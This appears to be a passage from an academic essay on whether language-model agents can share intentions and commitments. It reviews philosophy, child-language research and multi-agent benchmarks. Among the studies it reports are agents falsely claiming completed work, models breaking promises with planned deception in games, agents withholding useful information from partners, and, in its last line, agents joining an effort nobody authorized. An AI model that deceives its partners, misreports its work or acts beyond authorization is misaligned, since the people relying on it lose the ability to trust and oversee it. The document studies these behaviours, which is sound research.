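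Chai and Railton see the same division of work in their driverless car but regard it as a useful kind of agency, since a taxi would be no good if the passenger had to specify every turn. Joint intentions often concern means, so a machine isn't ruled out just because it has no say over final goals. Unequal status doesn't rule it out either, since an adult and a child can bake a cake together.

Robbins and colleagues' point about interests is more troubling. The programmer may think the agent is working with her while it is following operator instructions she can't see. The arrangement is then not out in the open, so it fails one of Bratman's five conditions. This doesn't prove she and the agent share no intention, because Bratman doesn't claim every condition is necessary. But if the hidden instructions conflict with the plan they discussed, his account gives her no reason to think they share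 one, however helpful the agent appears.

### Who has made the commitment

If "I'll do the tests while you fix the parser" is a commitment when a language model writes it, someone or something must be bound by it. When a human colleague writes it, the colleague is clearly the one bound. A language-model agent consists of a model, a conversation, some notes and the software around them, and any of these can change or end while the others continue, so it is less clear what is bound.

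Suppose the session ends before the agent has written any tests. The next morning a new session starts with the same model and a file of notes. If the notes mention the promise and the new session treats it as its own, the plan still guides what the system does. People also rely on diaries, and we still hold a forgetful colleague to a promise before he has checked his diary. But if the notes are missing, nothing in the new session connects it to the promise. The programmer can tell it what was said, and it may agree to write the tests, but that may be a new commitment rather than the original one.

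The model's weights stay the same from one session to the next, but it is hard to treat them as what is committed, because they may also be running in thousands of other conversations. In one of those, the model may be promising to leave those same tests alone. A person who made both promises would have contradicted himself, whereas the model is just taking part in two unconnected conversations.

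Copying makes this worse. Suppose the operator saves the system just after the promise and starts twenty copies from that point. All of them have the promise in their input, and each has an equal claim to have written it. The programmer wants only one set of tests. If only one copy is bound, nothing determines which one, and if every copy is bound, nineteen will duplicate the work unless they can find out that one has finished.

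The operator could avoid this by treating the promise as the service's. When a hotel clerk takes a booking, whoever is on duty that night has to honour it. Similarly, any copy of the model could run the tests, and the programmer would have grounds for complaint if none did. But the people who run a hotel answer for its bookings. If the service is bound in the same way, its operator has made the commitment and uses the model to carry it out.

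An operator can also override an agent, for example by telling it to drop the tests and work on something else. Gilbert's account can accommodate this if everyone understands from the start that the operator may intervene, because the programmer has then accepted a commitment with a way out, as Patty and Fred did. Gilbert also observes that people who become unable to continue usually just say so, without asking permission. An overridden agent could do the same. But if the operator also forbids it to mention the change, the programmer will keep fixing the parser, believing that the tests are coming. An operator who wants people to rely on an agent should at least let it tell them when it has to stop.

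An agent can meet some of the demands that a person could. It can explain why the tests are late, admit that it forgot them and write them at once, perhaps more graciously than José would. But a rebuke affects its later conduct only if someone keeps a record of it or trains the model on it. The agent also has no money or reputation of its own to make up for a missed release. A programmer who needs more than an apology has to go to the operator, the developer, or the person who put the agent on the project.

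### Partners of a lesser kind

In *What are we doing when we interact with LLMs?*, Strasser (2024) argues that philosophers who conclude from these difficulties that an agent is only a tool are setting their standards by ideal adults. She proposes asymmetric joint action, in which the participants don't need equal abilities, as when adults and young children act together. The less able partner needs only a minimal kind of agency and some means of coordination, such as anticipating what the other will do next, exchanging information, and having a minimal sense of commitment.

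Strasser allows that, in the most minimal case, only the human has this sense of commitment. That might describe how a programmer feels about an agent she has worked with for months. But feeling committed is different from being committed, and the two have no joint commitment because the agent isn't bound. The child in the comparison with children at least has wants of its own, and soon learns to treat an agreement as binding.

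Strasser also gives a practical reason for rejecting the view that machines are only tools. If a machine does something that nobody could have foreseen, people may excuse the humans involved, and since nobody can blame a tool either, no one is responsible. But recognising the machine as a minimal partner doesn't fill this gap unless the machine can answer for what it did, and a minimal partner can't be expected to do that. Rules that make operators responsible for their agents would fill the gap more directly.

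*Social Agency for Artifacts* (Symons and Abumusab, 2024) argues against a single threshold separating agents from everything else, and holds that agency comes in several kinds as well as degrees. A self-driving car may handle a motorway very well and still have almost no social agency. Pedestrians in Lisbon may expect cars to drive partly onto the pavement to let an ambulance through a narrow street, while the same move could alarm pedestrians in San Francisco. On this view, chatbots are social agents because they respond to social norms and affect people's relationships without direct human control.

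Symons and Abumusab separate social agency from moral agency, so they can say that a chatbot acts in the social world without saying that anyone should blame it. Crash investigators likewise need to know which decisions the car made and which the driver made, even if only people can be at fault. This approach is sensible for working out what a system did, but it is less helpful for joint commitment, which people either have or lack. Marta can't be partly entitled to object when José stops, although a system could have some of the abilities that such a commitment requires and lack others.

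People's impressions don't settle whether they and machines act jointly. Strasser says that people intuitively see working with machines as genuinely acting together. But Symons and Abumusab cite a 2022 review by Silver and colleagues, according to which people who work with robots tend not to report a sense of joint agency. The reviewed studies predate the chatbots that millions of people now use, and a robot that passes someone a part makes a very different impression from a system that writes "we're nearly done".

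In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) draw on sociology and anthropology to argue that people determine who counts as an agent in their dealings with one another, and that agency can't be found by examining an individual system. They argue that treating someone as an agent can't be separated from holding someone accountable, and that who counts as an agent can vary with the observer and the legal setting. They warn that companies may benefit from persuading the public that their models are agents, because blame can then shift from the company to the model.

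This would explain why the twenty copies are puzzling. If nothing inside them determines which one is obliged to write the tests, people may have to decide, just as they have decided through law when a company is bound by what its employee says. Symons and Abumusab discuss an assistant, announced by Google in 2023, that would attend meetings in a user's place. If it told colleagues that the user would write the tests, they would presumably expect the user to do so. People can decide through a social practice who answers for a promise, but the practice can't make an agent keep its plan or warn its partner, so the functional conditions still matter to anyone who relies on the agent.

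Even if a machine could be a party to a joint commitment, breaking that commitment would not necessarily wrong it morally. On Gilbert's account, Marta has a right against José that he keep walking. An agent that had made a joint commitment with the programmer would have a similar right against her, and she would owe it something if she abandoned the parser. But Gilbert says such rights are not moral rights, so the programmer could fail to give the agent what she owed it without doing anything morally wrong. Bratman would want a moral argument for any duty to the agent, for example that she had encouraged it to rely on her and that its reliance mattered. Whether its reliance matters morally depends on whether the agent has interests that she could damage, so someone who thinks it has none can accept that it is a party to the commitment and still deny that breaking the commitment harms it.

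## What conversation and partners add

On Gilbert's account, two people make a joint commitment by openly showing each other that they are ready for it, usually by talking. The psychologist Herbert Clark thought that talking was itself a joint action. In *Using Language* (1996), he compares a conversation to a waltz or a piano duet, in which neither person can do their part without adjusting to the other. If he's right, learning to converse would be learning one kind of joint action. A model trained on millions of conversations has learned what people say in them, but it may not have learned to adjust to a partner.

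### How speakers reach common ground

Clark and Edward Schaefer argued in "Contributing to Discourse" (1989) that a speaker alone can't add anything to a conversation. The speaker presents an utterance, and the hearer then shows uptake, which is evidence of having understood. The hearer might nod, say "okay", repeat the words, or give a reply that fits. They repair misunderstandings by asking questions or rephrasing. The utterance becomes part of their common ground once both believe the hearer has understood it well enough for their current purposes.

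This standard doesn't require complete certainty, so people don't need the endless acknowledgements in the example of the two programs. Someone writing down a phone number may repeat every digit, but a grunt is enough to acknowledge a remark about the weather.

Suppose a programmer and a human colleague are in the same office shortly before a release:

| Move | Words | What a transcript leaves out |
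|---|---|---|
| She presents a request | "Can you test the new one?" | She is pointing at a file on her screen |
| He holds back uptake and asks for clarification | "The new parser?" | A wrong guess would cost him an hour |
| She repairs the misunderstanding | "No, the date format." | She can see him opening the wrong file |
| He shows uptake and follows up | "Oh, okay. Every case?" | He wants to be home by six |
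| She answers and sets a limit | "Just leap years. I'm off at five." | It is ten to five, so he can't ask much more |
| He acknowledges by repeating | "Leap years, got it." | She will hold him to this tomorrow |

A transcript preserves the words and their order, and so most of the form of each conversational move. A model trained on many transcripts can learn that "The new parser?" calls for a yes or a correction, and that "got it" usually settles the matter. As Andreas's account would predict, it can probably also infer some of the circumstances the transcript leaves out, since people who mention when they are leaving tend to be short of time.

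But the model itself faces none of these pressures. The colleague asks his question because a wrong guess would waste his afternoon. If a model in pre-training wrongly predicts that he will start testing the parser at once, it doesn't lose an hour to testing the wrong thing.

### Children and live partners

Research on infants suggests that a responsive partner can matter even when a recording contains the same speech. Towards the end of their first year, infants get worse at telling apart sounds that their own language doesn't distinguish. Patricia Kuhl, Feng-Ming Tsao and Huei-Mei Liu (2003) gave infants from English-speaking homes 12 sessions of Mandarin between the ages of 9 and 10 months. According to the summary in *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception*, infants who interacted with the Mandarin speakers in person regained the ability to distinguish Mandarin sounds,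 while those who got the same training from video or audio recordings did not.

Infants can still learn some things from recordings, without a live partner. The same article describes infants who became better at recognising foreign-race faces after three weeks of daily videos, and 12-month-olds who regained sensitivity to foreign musical rhythms after passively listening to a CD at home. Infants also pick up statistical patterns in speech, and *Theta brain rhythms index perceptual narrowing in infant speech perception* treats this statistical learning and social interaction as separate influences on how they learn speech sounds.

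Jacqueline Sachs, Barbara Bard and Marie Johnson (1981) studied two hearing brothers whose parents were deaf. The older boy, who was nearly four, had heard English mainly on television and had little conversation with adults. His speech was behind for his age, and he put sentences together in unusual ways. After he began regular conversations with an adult, he improved quickly and the unusual constructions disappeared. However, the study concerns only one family, and a boy who lacked conversation may have lacked other things as well.

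A partner can also treat a child's sounds as meaningful before the child means anything by them. Wallis (2026), in *LLMs and the ZPD*, gives the example of Amara, who wakes up and makes a noise like "duck". Her grandfather concludes that she wants to visit the ducks and takes her to the pond. She learns that the noise gets her to the pond, and can learn later that it refers to the birds. Wallis doesn't test this theory of how children learn from adults, which is in the tradition of the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. Still, a recording can't respond to the learner's own attempts as the grandfather does.

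We can't infer much about language models from these studies. A live speaker may help an infant partly by holding their attention, whereas a model processes every word of a recording whether or not it is interesting. The studies also concern learning to speak or to hear differences between sounds, which is very different from acquiring a joint intention. The infants already had goals and an interest in people when the experiments began.

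### How rarely models check

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) measured how often models do the grounding that Clark describes. It found that models clarify and acknowledge less than people do and tend to write as if common ground already existed. Training on people's preferences made clarification and acknowledgment even less frequent, probably because someone comparing two replies will often prefer an answer over a clarifying question.

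In a later study, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) compared logs of real conversations with ChatGPT and Bing Chat to conversations in which a person played the assistant. They had GPT-4o-mini label the moves in each turn, after checking its labels against their own on a sample.

Their headline result, that people clarify three times as often as models (in 6% of turns compared with 2%), compares users with assistants. People who played assistants also clarified in only 2% of their turns, so assistants may just have less reason to ask. The other differences are harder to explain by role. Users followed up on what had been said 15.6 times as often as the models did, but only 1.7 times as often as the human assistants. The models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for human assistants. Users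 of the models had to correct misunderstandings in 18% of their turns, compared with 3% for people talking to a human assistant. The conversations were about different tasks, though, so part of the gap may come from what people were asking for.

Misunderstandings also tended to recur. In the ChatGPT logs, 12% of conversations began with a message that showed a misunderstanding, for example by repeating an earlier request. After one such message, the chance that the user's next message would also show a misunderstanding rose to 30%. Shaikh and colleagues describe this as failures compounding, but hard requests would produce the same pattern, since a model is likely to misunderstand them repeatedly.

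Clark's theory helps explain why users may notice the problem late. In that theory, a relevant reply is evidence of understanding, so a fluent answer suggests to users that the assistant knew what they wanted. The models also acknowledged requests more than people did, which Shaikh and colleagues say gives users a false sense of being understood.

The RIFTS benchmark compares models on 1,740 requests. A small model was trained to predict, from the user's first message alone, whether the user would later need to correct, clarify or follow up. The benchmark then scores whether an assistant asks a question where that would help and otherwise just answers. The models tested averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from guessing. They nearly always answered when no question was needed, but took the appropriate initiative in only about 2% of the other cases.

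This probably makes the models look worse than they are. One request that is supposed to need clarification is "What causes tailbone pain?", and many people would be happy with a direct answer. The tested models, such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, are also well behind the leading systems of late 2026. A more lasting result may be that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 54% when the predictor triggered an instruction to ask a question. The model could already ask but seldom did without being told when, which suggests that its training taught it how to ask for clarification but gave it little tendency to do so.

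### Rewarding a reply for what comes later

If assistants rarely ask because developers reward one reply at a time, rewarding the whole conversation should change this. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, tried it. They value each reply by its effect on how the conversation turns out:

value of a reply = average of R over possible continuations of the conversation

R = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + rating of engagement

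The score has three terms: task success, a penalty for making the user read and write a lot, and a rating from another language model. Task success might mean that the finished code passes its tests, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Having real people continue each conversation several ways would be slow and expensive, so a language model given the user's goal plays the user for a few turns.

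Suppose a user asks an assistant for "the report", and there are two reports that they are equally likely to mean. In this simplified example, getting the right report is worth 1, each reply the user has to read costs 0.1, and we leave out the engagement rating. After a wrong guess, half of users give up and half ask again and get the right one. If the assistant guesses, the value is:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.1) = 0.625

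If the assistant asks which report the user means, the user reads the question and then the right report, for a value of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so asking is better than guessing. A reward for the immediate reply alone would favour guessing, at 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, over asking, at −0.1, because a question never delivers a report. A reward that covers the whole conversation trains the assistant to ask when the answer is worth the extra reading. If the user means one particular report 90% of the time, guessing is worth 0.845, and the assistant should send that report without asking.

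Wu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B in this way on writing documents, coding and mathematics. Across the three tasks, it performed an average of 18.5% better than the same model instructed to ask questions. This is a relative gain on low scores. In mathematics, for example, accuracy was 16.5%, compared with 12.5%. Conversations were also about 13% shorter. Another model rated them 46% more interactive, which is less surprising because the training had rewarded a similar rating.

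They then had 201 people write documents with one of the assistants. People who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time than those who used the original. One participant complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". This study is stronger evidence than the simulated conversations, since real people can respond in ways a simulated user doesn't.

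Learning to ask questions also had drawbacks. On a test of ambiguous and unambiguous questions, the version trained on coding asked for clarification of 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16% for the original model. But it also failed to answer 28% of the unambiguous ones directly, up from about 10%. Some participants in the writing study said it asked for information they had already given. Clark's account requires the answer to a question to become part of the common ground, so asking is not enough if the partner then loses the answer.

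### Small models with a teacher

Wu and colleagues started with a model that already wrote well. Interaction might do more if it came earlier, as it does for children. To explore this, the BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on no more than 100 million words, added an interaction track in 2025. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that entrants could have a larger model respond to their small model's writing with scores, corrections or new text. In the organisers' baseline, the larger model rewrote the small model's continuations, and the small model learned to prefer the rewritten versions.

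The winning entry, *Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025), had a small model write 331,200 stories. A teacher scored each one for readability, coherence and creativity, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring stories more likely. A model pretrained on 90 million words and then trained this way scored higher than one pretrained on 500 million words without the reinforcement learning. Mayer Martins and colleagues conclude that about a million words of interactive learning improved storytelling as much as 410 million words of pretraining.

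That comparison overstates the benefit of interaction, because the model was trained to score well with the same teacher that measured its improvement. The million words also don't include the stories the model wrote. On other tests, the training made little difference to the model that had already been trained on the most text, except in keeping track of objects in a text, where its score rose from 30.3% to 33.1%. A model trained on only 20 million words hardly benefited. It learned to write longer stories, which earned a small bonus, but the teacher still scored them close to zero. As with the booking assistant, the training works only if the model already makes some good attempts that can be reinforced.

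Interaction did not beat plain text overall. On the challenge's combined score, the storytelling model got 37.6 and the organisers' interactive baseline got 37.3. A model with the same basic design, trained only to predict text, got 36.2, so a teacher may have helped slightly. But the best text-only baseline, which had a better design and training objective, got 43.5. Charpentier and colleagues concluded that interaction was "not currently as effective as simply pretraining on natural language corpora".

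The organisers have since dropped the separate track. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) explains that it attracted too few entries and that none outperformed the entries trained only on text. The 2025 scores are slightly more favourable to the track. The storytelling model had a higher combined score than both winners of the main text-only track, though one of those winners did better on language tasks. Entrants in 2026 may still use a teacher within the ordinary tracks, and will present their results at a workshop in late October.

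What the partner responds to may matter. In *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026) trained small models on speech addressed to children, then rewarded them according to different parental reactions. They predicted these reactions with other models, which they had trained on transcripts of real families.

The most useful reaction was reusing the child's sentence structure, as when a child says "I eat" and the parent answers "Mommy eats too". Rewarding sentences likely to get this response raised the share of grammatical sentences by 6 to 8 percentage points. Parents probably reuse well-formed sentences more often, so they provide information about grammar without meaning to teach it. Penalising sentences likely to make a parent say "what?" also helped, by 3 to 5 points, which is evidence that ordinary requests for clarification give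 a learner usable information. Rewarding sentences likely to get a warm or on-topic response made grammar worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that parents often stay on topic when they are rephrasing a child's mistake, so rewarding on-topic responses may have encouraged the mistakes.

None of these rewards reliably helped the models judge which of two nearly identical sentences was grammatical. The models had learned to produce better sentences, but they may not have learned a rule they could apply elsewhere.

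Other work has tried to teach small models to converse. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) trained a model on conversations between children and their caregivers and then applied reinforcement learning. According to its title, neither was enough to make the model communicative. *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (2025) found that small models often failed to answer what a teacher model had just written. Further training on telephone conversations, with help from the teacher model, made their replies more grammatical and cohesive. The replies became more relevant, but a model can give a relevant reply without checking whether anyone understood it.

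### Turning childhood into a training environment

A model might need to learn cooperation before conversation. *The SocialAI school* provides simple simulated grid worlds in which researchers can train agents on abilities that Tomasello and the psychologist Jerome Bruner found in children. Researchers can adjust the worlds to vary the social problem, and language models can take part through a text-only version.

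The abilities fall into several groups:

- Working out what another agent sees, and attending to something together.
- Understanding pointing, and later words.
- Learning by imitation, including role reversal. A child whom an adult tickles on the arm may tickle the adult's arm in return, having learned the adult's part from playing their own.
- Learning through routines, which Bruner called formats, and with help that a caregiver gradually withdraws, which he called scaffolding.

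In one set of case studies, agents trained by reinforcement learning have to interpret pointing in new situations. Another tests whether learning one role in a joint task helps an agent with its partner's role. Switching roles is closer to joint action than clarifying a request is, because Tomasello thinks a child can do it by seeing the task both as something "we" are doing and as two separate jobs.

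An agent could pass these tests without seeing the task in that way. For example, an agent that follows a pointing gesture to a reward may have learned only that rewards tend to be where the gesture points. "The SocialAI School" acknowledges this possibility, noting that people drive using their ability to track many moving objects, but that a driverless car might manage without it. The paper therefore presents the social abilities it tests as useful research goals, without claiming that an agent that succeeds in its environments would be socially competent.

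### Repair without a stake

Interaction demonstrably makes models better at repair. It can also make them cooperate more efficiently. In Wu and colleagues' study, the trained assistant asked more useful questions and people finished sooner. These are some of the things Bratman expects of partners, who respond to one another and fit their plans together.

Much of this didn't require live partners. A language model played the users in Wu and colleagues' study, another scored the stories, and Liu and colleagues built their substitute parents from transcripts. Recorded conversations therefore contain enough information to reconstruct a partner that responds. This counts against the sceptic's claim that text preserves only the products of people's activity, at least if the claim means that a learner can't recover the activity from text. But the small models didn't benefit just from reading more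 conversations; they had to make their own attempts and learn from the results.

There is much less evidence that interaction gives a model a stake in the shared goal. Wu and colleagues rewarded their model when the user succeeded, which gave the two a kind of common interest during training. But their experiments can't show whether the model learned to pursue the user's goal or just learned which questions tend to precede a good result. They also didn't test whether it would tell the user that a task was impossible, which Levesque and colleagues require of anyone with a joint goal.

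Researchers could look for a difference in cases where pleasing the user and helping them reach their goal require different responses. Suppose a user is delighted with a grant application that, unknown to them, exceeds the funder's word limit. A partner who was trying to get the grant would point this out, even if the user was tired, wanted to stop, and would rate the conversation lower as a result, whereas a model that had only learned to keep people satisfied would have no reason to mention it.

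## How well language-model agents work together

Suppose two language-model agents agree that one will fix a parser while the other writes its tests. If they really intend to do the job together, each should keep to the agreed division of work, so the testing agent shouldn't redesign the parser just because it has a better idea. An agent whose plans change should tell its partner, as Levesque and colleagues require. If the parser agent gets stuck, the testing agent should help, because it wants the whole job done. Neither should leave when a more rewarding job comes along.

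An agent that cared only about the finished program would do most of this too, because it helps get the program finished. Staying with the team when the agent would gain more by leaving is better evidence of a joint intention, but most experiments on teams of agents measure whether the team completes its task and don't include a temptation to leave.

### Two agents and one program

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 programming tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same program and could see only its own instructions. The two features were always compatible, which the researchers confirmed by writing joint solutions. But in 77% of the tasks, the reference solutions for the individual features conflicted, so agents that ignored each other were likely to write conflicting code.

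The agents worked on separate copies of the program and couldn't see each other's changes. They could send messages at any time, and the partner received them at its next step. Each agent could take up to 100 actions. The researchers then merged the two copies and ran the tests for both features, and a pair succeeded only if every test passed. For comparison, the researchers had a single agent add both features.

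| Model | Tasks solved by one agent | Tasks solved by a pair | Share of solo success that pairs kept, adjusted for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 | 183 | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 | 168 | 60% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 | 91 | 46% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 141 | 87 | 63% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 | 30 | 68% |

Every model did worse in pairs than alone. The two best solved nearly half of the tasks alone but only about a quarter in pairs. MiniMax-M2 was fairly good at coding, but its success rate fell the most, so being good at coding doesn't make an agent good at sharing work. On a smaller set of 46 tasks, adding more agents lowered the success rate further, from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

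The difficulty of splitting work, which people face too, is unlikely to explain this loss. In a later version of the paper, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine tasks out of ten under the same constraints, while agents solved three. Agents running the best models also failed about half the time when working together on tasks where each could add its own feature alone.

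The agents spent up to 20% of their actions on messages, but pairs that could send messages succeeded no more often than pairs that couldn't. Messages did help the agents avoid editing the same lines. When an agent sent a plan in its first message, edits conflicted in 29% of cases, compared with 52% otherwise.

One task shows why avoiding collisions wasn't enough. Both agents had to extend a function that groups a list, for example users by city. One was adding an option to treat "CA" and "ca" as different, and the other was adding an option to reverse the order. They exchanged ten messages, totaling over 3,000 words, mostly about who would edit which lines. The first agent correctly said that its option should be off by default. The second later described it as on by default and neither noticed, so the default never became what Clark calls common ground.

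### Broken promises and wrong expectations

Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failures by pairs of agents and assigned each a cause. In 42% of them, an agent had a wrong expectation of its partner. For example, one agent announced exactly where it would insert code that its partner planned to use, but the partner carried on as if that code wouldn't exist. Another 32% came from broken commitments. In one, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so, but the merged program contained no such check. The remaining 26% came from poor communication, as when an agent asked which approach its partner preferred and never got an answer.

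The figure for broken commitments is a share of failures, so it doesn't measure how often agents broke their promises, and they may have kept most of them. With only 50 failures, the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 45%. The agent that reported the missing check may also have believed it was there, in which case it made a mistake but didn't go back on its word.

*Empty Commitments* (2026) studies promises that an agent can't keep because of how its developers have set it up, such as a promise to check a program again tomorrow when nothing will restart the agent. It distinguishes these from feasible promises that an agent later breaks. An agent that makes promises it can't keep needs a more accurate idea of what it can do, rather than more resolve.

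Khatua and colleagues suggest that the wrong expectations come from training, though the experiments didn't test this. Developers train models to be wary of claims they can't verify, since users may try to mislead them. But an agent can't verify what its partner has done in a separate copy of the program, so it has to rely on what the partner reports. If this explanation is right, some agents ignored their partners because of caution that is useful elsewhere.

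In some successful runs, the agents behaved much more like partners. They explicitly confirmed a division of work, or one agent proposed two complete plans and the other picked one. Khatua and colleagues describe such behaviour as rare and unprompted. They also list a pattern in which agents divided a file by exact line numbers, but this was not entirely unprompted, because the instructions told them to do it. The instructions also required each agent to send its partner a final report, so an agent that sent one was following instructions as well as doing what Levesque and colleagues would expect of a partner.

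### Acting on what a partner believes

Wrong expectations were the most common cause of failure. Earlier work had found a related weakness in simulated conversations. *Doing Things with Words* (Lombardi and Lenci, 2025) tested whether a simulated character chooses actions that fit what another character believes and says. Lombardi and Lenci wrote 200 short scenarios and ran them in Concordia, a program in which a language model plays the characters and narrates what happens.

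In one scenario, a character asks, "Can you open the window?" when the handle is broken. If only the listener knows it is broken, the question is a request, and the listener should explain that the window won't open. If only the speaker knows, the listener should try to open it. If both know, and each knows the other knows, the speaker presumably wants to find out whether the window can be opened anyway. The words are the same each time, so the model can't choose the right action just by recognising the sentence.

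The model often picked the wrong action from four options. Telling it explicitly what each character believed about the other's knowledge made no clear difference. It also described the consequences of actions poorly. Its descriptions of the effects on the characters received an average coherence rating of 2.11 at best, on a scale from 1 to 5.

Lombardi and Lenci conclude that success on earlier tests of this kind may have come from memorised patterns. Their results support this for the model they used, GPT-4o-mini, which was already small when they ran the experiment in November 2024. They report no human scores on the same scenarios, and people might disagree about some of the expected answers. GPT-4o-mini also produced the coherence ratings, though two people checked them. The results are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. Still, both this study and CooperBench describe agents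 that have information about their partners but fail to use it when choosing what to do.

### Newer models and enforced rules

A later study, *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), also found that pairs of agents did worse than single agents. On 47 CooperBench tasks, one agent solved 26, and two agents running the same model and working as equals solved fewer. Du and colleagues excluded 183 of the benchmark's 652 tasks from their full evaluation as broken, so the original scores probably understate how well both single agents and pairs can do.

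Pairs using Relic, a system that Du and colleagues built, solved 28 of the 47. Agents in Relic propose rules after something goes wrong, such as requiring a second agent to review any change to code that others depend on. Once the team adopts a rule, software enforces it by assigning a reviewer or refusing to merge unreviewed work. The rule applies to a role, so any agent that takes over the role must follow it.

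In another experiment, the researchers gave rules that one team had developed to new agents working on a different program. The new agents' programs passed 25.4% of the checks without the rules, 34.6% when the agents could read the rules, and 41.2% when software also applied them. Reading what earlier agents had learned clearly helped, which is some evidence that agents can learn from text. But the further gain from the software suggests that the agents did not follow the written rules perfectly.

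This resembles the hotel whose night clerk honours a booking that someone else took. It is a sensible way to build a reliable team, but we can infer less about the agents' intentions from their behaviour, because an agent that can't merge its work without a review isn't keeping a promise when it gets one.

*CoCoBench* (2026) tested teams on planning physical tasks. Average success fell only slightly as teams grew, from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four, and the results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed fairly stable. The steep decline in CooperBench may therefore be specific to its tasks or to the older models it tested. In a comparison of four models, a single planner that received everyone's information succeeded 48.0% of the time. Separate planners succeeded 39.6% of the time when they could communicate and 36.7% when they couldn't, so communication closed about a quarter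 of the gap with the single planner.

### When leaving pays

In all these tasks, the agents did best by finishing the job, but games can put partners' interests in conflict. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and other models from the same period play simple two-player games repeatedly. GPT-4 did well for itself in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. However, it stopped cooperating for good after the other player defected once. It did badly when the players had to agree on one of two options and each preferred a different one. People often solve this by taking turns, but GPT-4 tended to keep choosing the option it preferred. It coordinated better when asked to predict the other player's move before making its own. These models are long out of date, but the last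 result fits the later finding that agents often fail to use what they know about a partner.

An agent may also fail to help a partner even when helping would do it no harm. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested agents that were told to maximise the group's revenue, in a setting where sharing information neither helped nor hurt the sharer. Several widely used models withheld information anyway. They had the skill to do the task, since they understood it and did almost as well as possible when the experiment shared information automatically. A small bonus for sharing got them to help. Other models lacked the skill and improved when given explicit steps.

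This is some of the best evidence that failures of skill and failures of cooperation are distinct. It also suggests that an agent may not adopt a shared goal just because its instructions state one, since a partner who wanted the group to succeed would pass on a useful fact without a bonus.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested promises directly, with nine models and six games. In one game, each player has five tokens and can put any number into a common pool. The experimenters multiply the pool by 1.5 and divide it equally. If three players promise five tokens each and keep their word, each ends up with:

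(15 × 1.5) / 3 = 7.5

If one of them secretly contributes nothing, that player gets:

5 + (10 × 1.5) / 3 = 10

The other two get 5 each. Breaking the promise therefore earns the player 2.5 more and costs the other two 5 between them.

Across all the games, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases, with model averages ranging from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash. But the total includes games in which a change of mind helps everyone. If all the players have announced that they are going to the same small bar, a player who stays home instead is better off and makes the bar less crowded for the others. Models departed from their announcements 73% of the time when they could gain without harming the group, compared with 38% when they could gain only at the group's expense.

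These results are weaker evidence about commitment than they look. The researchers assigned the promises instead of letting the models make their own. They also instructed each model to maximise its own payout, and nothing in the game made an announcement binding. A person in the same position might reasonably treat the announcement as a bluff. Shi and colleagues argue that a model willing to break an assigned promise would probably break its own too, but people often feel more bound by promises they chose to make.

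*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had three models form a private plan, make a public announcement and then act, over ten rounds. When a model departed from its announcement, it had usually planned to do so, rather than forgetting its promise or changing its mind. In the conditions with the most deception, the departure was planned more than 90% of the time. Honesty wasn't a fixed trait, since the same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break almost every promise in another.

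In the first study, by contrast, when the models broke a promise, most of their explanations didn't mention it. The researchers take this as a sign that the models weren't deceiving anyone deliberately. But they had asked for only brief reasoning, so the models may have left it out. The second study asked the models for a plan in advance and found plenty of premeditation.

It also found that some models treated announcements as binding and others did not, and that this difference affected their payoffs from the first round. Two parties can't form a joint commitment in Gilbert's sense unless they agree on what counts as expressing readiness for one. They have no joint commitment, for example, when one model means "I'll contribute five" as a promise and another takes it as an opening move.

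### How people treat a machine partner

People can feel committed to a machine that has no commitment to them. In a 2019 experiment by Marcell Székely and colleagues, people played an increasingly boring video game with what they believed was a robot partner. They played longer when the robot seemed to have put effort into the shared task. People react to human partners in much the same way, so cues of effort can apparently produce a sense of commitment without any evidence that the partner has intentions.

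This feeling has limits when money is involved. Jurgis Karpus and colleagues (2021) had people play economic games with either a human or an AI. The players expected the AI to be as cooperative as a person but were less likely to cooperate in return and more willing to exploit it. In a later study by the same group, people in the United States exploited cooperative machines more than cooperative humans, while people in Japan treated the two about equally, which suggests that how much people think they owe a machine depends partly on where they live.

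Choices in a game don't show whether people feel let down when a machine fails them. Better evidence would be people demanding an explanation from the agent itself, or forgiving it more readily when it had warned them that it couldn't finish. Annoyance isn't enough, since people also get annoyed at printers.

### Commitment or skill

The software failures look mostly like failures of skill. Agents misjudged what their partners were doing, left questions unanswered and reported work that didn't exist, often while trying to avoid conflicts. An agent could make all these mistakes while intending to finish the job with its partner. Lack of skill is a weaker explanation for the failures in the games and the cases of withheld information, because the models understood the situation and still broke their word or failed to help. But their instructions or payoffs often gave them a reason to do so,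 or no reason not to.

Agents' success at working together is just as ambiguous. Developers reward agents for completing tasks, and an agent trained this way will often keep its promises because doing so completes the task. However, there is evidence that agents can coordinate without being told to. In August 2026, METR reported that hundreds of agents had joined a shared effort that nobody had authorized.

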